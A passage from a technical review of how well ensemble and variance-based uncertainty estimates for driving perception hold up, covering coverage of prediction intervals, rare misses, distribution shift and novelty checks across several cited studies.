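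This failure is striking, but it only partly applies to the full method, which combines member disagreement with predicted variance. Timans and colleagues describe an ensemble's uncertainty as the standard deviation of its members' coordinates, which leaves out predicted variance. Their result is probably stronger evidence against using disagreement alone than against combining the two.

The best evidence on predicted variance for road images comes from Kim and Huang, who found that the depth network MonoProb's errors on KITTI were nearly twice as large as its predicted variance implied. If those errors were Gaussian, the network's 90% intervals would contain the true depth only about 60% of the time. An ensemble of such networks would probably do little better, because its members would hardly disagree on familiar roads.

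Intervals can reach their target coverage once engineers set their widths on held-out data. Timans and colleagues rescaled the spread of a detector ensemble this way and reached their 90% target on BDD100K, both overall and within classes such as cars, buses and pedestrians. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) did the same with one detector's predicted variance. They set the interval for each side of the box to 90% coverage. Each side then misses at most 10% of the time, which guarantees that all four intervals are right for at least 60% of boxes. In their tests, all four were right for 72% of boxes on both KITTI and BDD100K. Independent errors would give 66%, so errors on different sides of a box tend to occur together.

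The predicted variance was still useful because it made the intervals tighter. Fixed-width intervals covered slightly more boxes, 75% on KITTI and 74% on BDD100K. But on KITTI, the average IoU between the true box and the outer edge of the interval was 75.0% with fixed widths and 80.4% with widths scaled by the predicted variance.

Ries and colleagues split their data at random, so cars from the same drive may well have appeared on both sides of the split. Their figures show that recalibration works in familiar conditions, but don't measure how well calibrated the network's variance was before recalibration.

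### Near cars, far cars and hidden cars

Prediction intervals can easily have the right coverage overall but cover distant vehicles poorly. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles are far away and the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 m for near vehicles and 1.9 m for far ones. If a system predicts a standard deviation of 1.19 m for every vehicle, its 90% intervals cover 95% of the near vehicles and 70% of the far ones, which averages to 90%. A single correction factor would change nothing, since the overall coverage is already right. Results therefore need to be broken down by distance, though few papers do so.

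Kim and Huang's breakdown shows the opposite pattern to the example. MonoProb was most overconfident in the nearest distance range, where a Gaussian 90% interval would cover only about 40% of cases. Correcting the overall scale left the predicted uncertainty too small at the nearest and farthest distances and too large in between. The predicted uncertainty also varied too much between pixels. When it rose tenfold, the actual error rose only 5.5-fold, so the error bars were most overconfident for the pixels with the lowest predicted uncertainty, which a controller would rely on most.

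Timans and colleagues found something similar when they sorted boxes by size on BDD100K. Fixed-width intervals covered small objects well but missed many large ones, which are often the nearest on a road. Scaling the widths by the ensemble's disagreement made coverage more even across sizes, but it also made intervals slightly wider on average and somewhat lowered coverage of small objects. This more even coverage is one of the clearer benefits of an ensemble in familiar scenes, and it would not have been visible from overall coverage alone.

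A box interval that is slightly too narrow in pixels can be several metres too narrow for a distant car once a system converts it to distance. Suppose a camera shows a car as 54 pixels tall at 20 m and 18 pixels tall at 60 m. If the system calculates distance from that height, a one-pixel error changes the result by about 0.4 m at 20 m and by more than 3 m at 60 m.

Feng and colleagues measured how strongly a detector's predicted variance, relative to box size, correlated with distance and occlusion for cars in KITTI. For the camera detector, the correlation was 0.09 with distance and 0.49 with occlusion. For the LiDAR detector, it was 0.55 with distance and 0.13 with occlusion. These patterns are plausible, because another car can hide part of a box in an image, while a distant car returns few laser points. They show that the variance responds to the right causes for each sensor, but checking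 whether it responds by the right amount would require coverage figures for visible and occluded cars.

*Query2Uncertainty* includes a simple baseline that any ensemble should have to beat. It sets the variance to a linear function of the object's distance, with two constants for each output, without using the image. If five networks can't produce better intervals than this, their disagreement adds little beyond the fact that distant objects are harder to locate.

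Objects that the detector misses have no interval, so they don't count against coverage. Timans and colleagues note that their guarantee applies only to detected objects. If a detector finds 95% of vehicles and its intervals cover 90% of those, only 85.5% of all vehicles have a correct interval. The missed vehicles are probably the small and hidden ones for which the intervals would have been worst.

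### Misses too rare to count

Calibration at 90% is also a weak guide to the errors that cause crashes. A system that processes ten frames per second with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would miss once every 17 minutes on average. Engineers usually estimate such rates by extending the Gaussian into its tails, where a 99.99% interval reaches 3.89 standard deviations on each side of the estimate.

Real errors may not follow the Gaussian that far. *Student's t distribution* is a bell curve with heavier tails, and with five degrees of freedom it looks fairly similar to a Gaussian near the middle. Suppose the errors follow it and the stated variance is exactly right:

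| Interval | Miss rate if errors are Gaussian | Miss rate with heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

A test at 90% would suggest that the intervals are slightly too cautious. At 99.99%, they miss 40 times as often as stated.

Kim and Huang's results suggest that depth errors have heavy tails. They sorted KITTI pixels into 20 groups by stated uncertainty, then compared that uncertainty with each group's median error, which a few huge mistakes hardly affect, and with its root mean squared error, which they can dominate. Once MonoProb's overall scale was corrected, the average mismatch was 30% by the median and 97% by the root mean squared error. The two figures should be about the same if errors are Gaussian with a constant variance within each group.

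An ensemble's total variance can't fix this on its own, because replacing the members' predictions with a single Gaussian fixes the shape of the tails whatever the variance is. The alternative is to count misses directly, which takes a great deal of data. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, an engineer needs that chance to be at most 5%, which works out at

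n ≈ 3 / p.

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 independent cases with no misses. If there is one miss, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases.

Public datasets are too small to confirm very low miss rates. BDD100K has 10,000 validation images, so checking one vehicle per image and finding no misses would only show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 3,300. Adding consecutive frames wouldn't help much because they are too alike. If there were no misses in the 150 nuScenes scenes that Xiong and colleagues used, that would show only that fewer than 2% of similar scenes contain a miss.

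The same assurance for each of ten kinds of case would take 300,000 independent cases without a miss. A vehicle that has to be this safe therefore can't rely on the measured coverage of its intervals alone. It needs protection that still works when an interval is wrong, such as a second kind of sensor or the fixed 15 m buffer in Li and colleagues' cruise controller.

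## Whether the intervals hold in unfamiliar scenes

The main argument for running several networks is that errors grow in unfamiliar scenes, but the variance each network predicts may not. For the intervals to hold, disagreement between the networks, which is small on familiar roads, must then make up the missing variance.

Disagreement may have to rise a great deal to keep the intervals calibrated. Suppose that on familiar images the predicted variance is 1.5 m², the disagreement is 0.2 m² and the ensemble's average squared error is 1.7 m², so the intervals are calibrated. In heavy snow the average squared error rises to 16 m² while the predicted variance stays at 1.5 m². Disagreement would then have to rise to 14.5 m², over 70 times its old value. If it rises only tenfold, to 2 m², and errors are Gaussian, the 90% intervals cover 56% of cases, so they miss more than four times as often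 as stated. A single member would do worse, because by the error identity its squared error averages 18 m², and its intervals cover only 37% of cases.

### Trained on synthetic streets, tested on real ones

Gustafsson and colleagues ran the most thorough driving experiment on this question in their 2019 comparison, which introduced AUCE. They trained every network only on computer-generated scenes and tested it on real ones, so every test image was unfamiliar.

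The first task was depth completion. The network receives a camera image and a map of LiDAR distances covering about 4% of the pixels, and outputs a distance and a variance for every pixel. The 18,930 training images came from Virtual KITTI, a simulated dataset with ten versions of each frame in different weather and light. The 1,000 test images came from the real KITTI.

Gustafsson and colleagues trained 33 networks in the same way and drew random ensembles of 1 to 32 members from them, with 16 different draws at most sizes. They compared each ensemble with MC dropout using as many passes as the ensemble had members. Both methods got better at ranking pixels by error as members or passes were added, and ensembles were better at every size. Measured by AUCE, ensembles became better calibrated as they grew, while dropout became steadily worse calibrated with more passes. An ensemble of one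 is a single network with a variance output, so the ensembles' improvement came from the extra members.

Extra members and extra dropout passes both add disagreement and tend to reduce the error of the average, so coverage should rise in both cases. The single networks were therefore probably overconfident, and the dropout intervals probably became too wide. The dropout result may depend on the settings, since those networks switched off half the units after seven of their blocks. The paper concedes that careful tuning could close the gap on individual tasks, but ensembles have no dropout rate to tune.

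The second task was to label every pixel in Cityscapes after training on 2,975 synthetic street scenes. The average overlap between predicted and true regions is 76% when the network design is trained on Cityscapes itself, but only in the low forties after synthetic training. Gustafsson and colleagues trained 26 networks and drew eight ensembles of each size from them, up to 16 members. As the ensembles grew, their calibration error fell steeply and then levelled off, and they went from clearly overconfident to slightly conservative. Dropout stopped improving while it was still somewhat overconfident.

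We would expect the levelling off, because expected disagreement is already at 80% of its limit with five members and 94% with sixteen. The slight overshoot is more worrying, because averaging makes predictions less confident by an amount that depends on how much the members differ, while the correction required depends on how overconfident the predictions are. The two amounts nearly matched on Cityscapes, but the method doesn't ensure that they will match in snow or with a new camera.

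These are the best results for ensembles in unfamiliar driving scenes, but three details of the set-up limit them. The depth networks had real LiDAR measurements scattered across each test image, which a camera-only headway estimator would not have. The repeated draws also shared most of their networks. Any two ensembles of 32 from a pool of 33 have at least 31 members in common, so close agreement between them is weak evidence of how 32 newly trained networks would do. And in the labelling task, the main part of every network started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet. The paper attributes the success of ensembles to random starting weights, but only the remaining layers of these networks had them.

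### Coverage after a change of data

Four years later, Gustafsson and the same two colleagues measured coverage directly and got much less favourable results. Their 2023 benchmark contains no driving data, but its tasks are similar in form to headway estimation. Each requires estimating one number from a small image, such as the number of cells in a microscope picture.

They compared five methods, including a single network with a variance output and the full deep ensemble, which they call a Gaussian ensemble. They trained 20 networks per method on each dataset and built five ensembles of five from them. Before testing, they adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of a held-out set that resembled the training data.

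| Task | Change between training and test | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cells | None | About 90% for all five methods |
| Counting cells | 50–150 cells in training, 1–200 in the test | 59% for the deep ensemble |
| Brain tumour size | Different scans from the same collection | 82–89% |
| Wealth from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Heart volume | Contracted hearts in training, relaxed ones in the test | 60–80% |
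| Skin lesion size | Austria to Australia | 82% at best |
| Area of cell nuclei | Different hospitals | 55–70% for most methods |
| Area of buildings | Two American cities to rural Austria | 81% at best |

The last six rows use real images, and none of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of them. Intervals with 80% and 95% target coverage showed much the same pattern.

The ensemble's overall coverage of 59% overstates its coverage on unfamiliar images, because the average includes familiar ones. If the test counts are spread evenly from 1 to 200, about half of the test images fall inside the training range. If coverage on that half stayed at 90%, it was about 28% on the other half. Under the same assumptions, a single network with a variance output, which covered 54% overall, had about 18% coverage on the unfamiliar half.

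Coverage fell gradually as the researchers widened the range of test counts, so there was no clear point at which the intervals became unsafe. On the real datasets, coverage was generally worst where the average error had risen most. A rise in error can therefore warn of poor coverage, but measuring it requires labelled images from the new setting, and an engineer who has those can directly count how often the true value falls outside the interval.

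The building task most resembles taking a car to a new city. The researchers trained the networks on Austin and Chicago, then tested them on rural Austria, Vienna, and Kitsap County in Washington State. Coverage showed no clear trend, although one might expect Vienna and Kitsap County to be easier than rural Austria. An engineer may therefore find it hard to guess which new city will be a problem.

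The benchmark's adjustment widens or narrows every interval by the same amount, whereas the single factor described earlier multiplies every width. Multiplying would change the intervals with the most disagreement by more, so the coverage of an ensemble adjusted that way could differ from these figures.

### Better is a different claim from good enough

The 2019 comparison recommends ensembles as the new default method, and the 2023 benchmark warns that every method it tested can become highly overconfident. These conclusions are compatible because, of the methods tested, ensembles came closest on average to the target coverage on the six real datasets.

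A developer can choose between an ensemble and MC dropout by comparing their coverage, but a controller that turns a 90% interval into a braking margin needs the coverage to be close to 90%. On the shifted cell images, using five networks instead of one raised coverage from 54% to 59%, so the ensemble's intervals still missed the true value 41% of the time instead of 10%.

The relative result also had an exception on the images of cell nuclei, where intervals of one fixed width, set on held-out data, clearly had the best coverage. Every method that varied the width from image to image, including both kinds of ensemble, did worse, and Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why.

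### Detectors in snow, darkness and a new city

Recent driving research has done little to settle whether the intervals hold in unfamiliar scenes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests two 3D object detectors on nuScenes under several kinds of simulated shift, including snow, fog and motion blur for both detectors. Its baselines include a six-member deep ensemble, but it reports the ensemble's results only for familiar scenes. Its main score, the miscalibration area, is the same quantity as AUCE, and the table gives it in percentage points for the position of an object's centre.

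| Source of the variance | Camera, familiar | Camera, shifted | LiDAR, familiar | LiDAR, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-member ensemble | 28.9 | – | 23.1 | – |
| One network's variance output | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| The same, with a fitted factor for each class | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Linear function of distance, for each class | 2.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

The ensemble did remarkably badly. If errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is a fraction k of the right size, the miscalibration area is

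½ − (2/π) arctan k.

An area of 28.9 points corresponds to a k of about 0.34, at which 90% intervals would cover only 43% of cases. However, the method takes its variance from the spread of the members' boxes, so this is another result about disagreement alone. Box matching also hurt performance. In crowded scenes it merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones, and the camera ensemble's average precision fell to 33.2, compared with 38.3 for a single network. Doubling the ensemble to 12 members did not solve the problem.

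Among the simpler methods in the other rows, the rule based only on distance beat the camera network's raw variance in familiar scenes but was the worst of the three in shifted ones. It gives an object at 30 m the same variance in snow as in sunshine. The network's own variance output held up much better, which suggests it responded at least partly to the poor images. The fitted factors still helped under shift but lost most of their advantage.

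Calibration worsened more in a new city than in simulated weather. A camera detector trained in Boston had a miscalibration area of 10.1 points in Singapore, and factors fitted in Boston lowered that only to 8.6. Simulated darkness barely changed the miscalibration area of the camera network's raw variance (4.2 points, against 4.4 in normal light). For LiDAR, the test closest to a change of sensor was removing some of the laser beams, which raised the area from 1.5 to 6.0 points even with the fitted factors.

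All these figures probably understate the problem, because the score covers only detections within 2 m of a real object's centre and so leaves out the largest errors. If snow makes the detector place a car 6 m too far away, the benchmark records a false alarm and a missed car, not a 6 m error. The earlier comparison of five detectors with one has the same limitation.

### Five detectors and a stop sign

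A second recent study does test an ensemble in adverse conditions, though it measures the probability that an object is present instead of a distance. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors of different designs on a car's approach to a stop sign. All five had trained on COCO's everyday photographs. The researchers averaged the five probabilities for "stop sign" and used their standard deviation as the measure of disagreement. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, which they put at 25.55 m for 30 mph on a dry road.

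The tests covered 972 simulated approaches that varied cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects in front of the sign, then 1,056 more with harsher settings. Fog and low light affected the detectors most, and disagreement generally widened as conditions got worse. In clear weather with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the detectors' average was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 m. The detectors disagreed widely over much of that stretch, so their disagreement could have triggered an alarm.

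The results from a real car were less reassuring. In one drive at 25 mph, a person partly blocked the sign. All five detectors missed it from 39 m down to the stopping distance of 19 m, so the average probability and the disagreement both stayed near zero. The average passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. In another drive, at 10 mph, the average fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, then recovered. This time the disagreement rose sharply.

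The pattern follows from the arithmetic of a standard deviation. Suppose each detector gives the sign either 0.9 or nothing:

| Detectors that see the sign | Average probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As fog thickens, the detectors lose the sign one after another, so their disagreement peaks in moderately difficult scenes and falls back to zero in the worst ones. Vassilev and colleagues also count any probability below 0.2 as zero, which removes any small differences left when every detector gives the sign a low probability.

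The researchers suggest treating a low average with a low spread as evidence that the whole system has failed. This works in a test where they know a road sign is present. On the road, five detectors also give a low average and a low spread when the verge is empty, so these values can't distinguish a missed sign from an absent one.

### How members come to agree on a wrong distance

Distance estimates can fail in the same way. Suppose all five members estimate distance from a vehicle's height in the image, and every car in the training data is about 1.5 m tall. A trailer 0.9 m tall and 12 m away appears as tall as a car at 20 m, so the members might estimate 19.7, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.3 m. Their disagreement is 0.04 m². Adding a predicted variance of 1.5 m² gives a 90% interval of 18 to 22 m, but the trailer is 6 m closer than the lower end of that interval.

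Like height, the point where the tyres meet the road indicates distance. On the training images both cues give the same distance, so the training loss does little to favour either one. Suppose three members rely on height and estimate that the trailer is 20 m away, while two rely on the tyres and estimate 12 m. The mean is 16.8 m, the disagreement is 15.4 m², and the interval from 10 to 23.6 m contains the true distance. Disagreement therefore widens the interval for the trailer only if the members happened to learn different cues. Networks with the same design and training images probably tend to learn whichever cue is easiest, and random starting weights may not be enough to change that.

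Mixing different designs, as the cruise controller does, should help, but the stop-sign drive shows that it isn't always enough. The five detectors in that drive came from different families but shared a training set. The person in front of the sign also hid part of the evidence, which no choice of design could recover.

The range of answers in the training data can have a similar effect. Networks trained only on images with 50 to 150 cells may all predict close to 150 for an image with 198, which would explain why the ensemble covered so few of those cases. The cruise controller's networks were trained on headways of 1 to 25 m, so all six might put a car at 40 m near 25 m. That error is on the cautious side and the one for the low trailer is dangerous, but the networks disagree little in both cases.

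This may also explain why ensembles did well in the move from synthetic to real streets. Real textures, light and sensor noise change almost every part of an image, and the synthetic training didn't determine how the members should respond to those changes, so they had many opportunities to differ. A single misleading object in an otherwise ordinary scene gives them far fewer. The fire-truck run changed the vehicle, the light and the weather together, so it can't show which of them raised the variance.

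### Novelty scores as a second check

Another kind of check measures how closely an image resembles the training data, without comparing any estimates. In the 2023 benchmark, each network condenses an image into 512 numbers, called features, before producing its estimate. Gustafsson and colleagues tried two ways of scoring how unusual these features are. One fits a mixture of four Gaussians to the features of the training images and computes the new image's probability density under that mixture. The other takes the average distance between the new image's features and those of the ten most similar training images. The system gives no estimate if the score passes a cutoff, which they set so that 95% of familiar held-out images still received one.

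The Gaussian mixture worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets and poorly on the real ones. The table shows one synthetic and one real dataset, for a single network with a variance output. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Task | Coverage on all images | Images accepted | Coverage on accepted images | Implied coverage on rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells, wider range | 54% | 54% | 89% | 13% |
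| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% | 68% |

On the cell images, the score rejected nearly half of the test set, and these were almost exactly the images whose intervals were wrong. On the heart scans it rejected 29%, but the intervals for those images were only slightly worse than the rest. The rejected scans were unusual for the network, but this was a poor predictor of whether its estimate was inaccurate.

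Rejecting images by the mixture score still worked better than rejecting them by variance. For ensembles, the mixture score also beat disagreement in most cases, which is evidence that disagreement isn't the best available sign of an unfamiliar image. Combining a deep ensemble with the mixture score brought coverage closest to the target overall, but it also rejected the most images. Among the five rejection methods, every improvement in coverage came with more rejected images.

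A driving system cannot skip estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead as easily as a medical system can pass a scan to a doctor. If the cutoff rejects 5% of familiar images, a system processing ten frames per second would reject one every two seconds on average, even on familiar roads. A cutoff that rejects fewer images would cause fewer interruptions but also catch fewer unfamiliar scenes.

*Query2Uncertainty* uses novelty more gently, to adjust each object's variance. It compares the features of a detected object with those of correctly detected objects from training and raises the variance if they look unusual. Under the simulated shifts, this lowered the miscalibration area from 3.8 to 3.5 points for the camera detector and from 5.3 to 4.0 for LiDAR, compared with the fitted factors alone. It made almost no difference in Singapore (8.6 to 8.4) and increased the area when the LiDAR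 data were spatially misaligned (7.6 to 8.9). The method caps the adjustment at 30% of the variance for the camera and 15% for LiDAR, so that odd scores can't cause large corrections. A 30% larger variance makes an interval only 14% wider, so the adjustment can't correct an interval that should be twice as wide.

Feature scores may also fail in the same scenes as the ensemble. If a network mistakes the low trailer for an ordinary car at 20 m, its features for the trailer may resemble those of such a car, in which case the score will be normal. A monitor built on a separate network could avoid this. SelfOracle, the image-reconstruction monitor in the steering tests described earlier, uses a separate network, but it caught fewer failures than an ensemble of five in all three tests.
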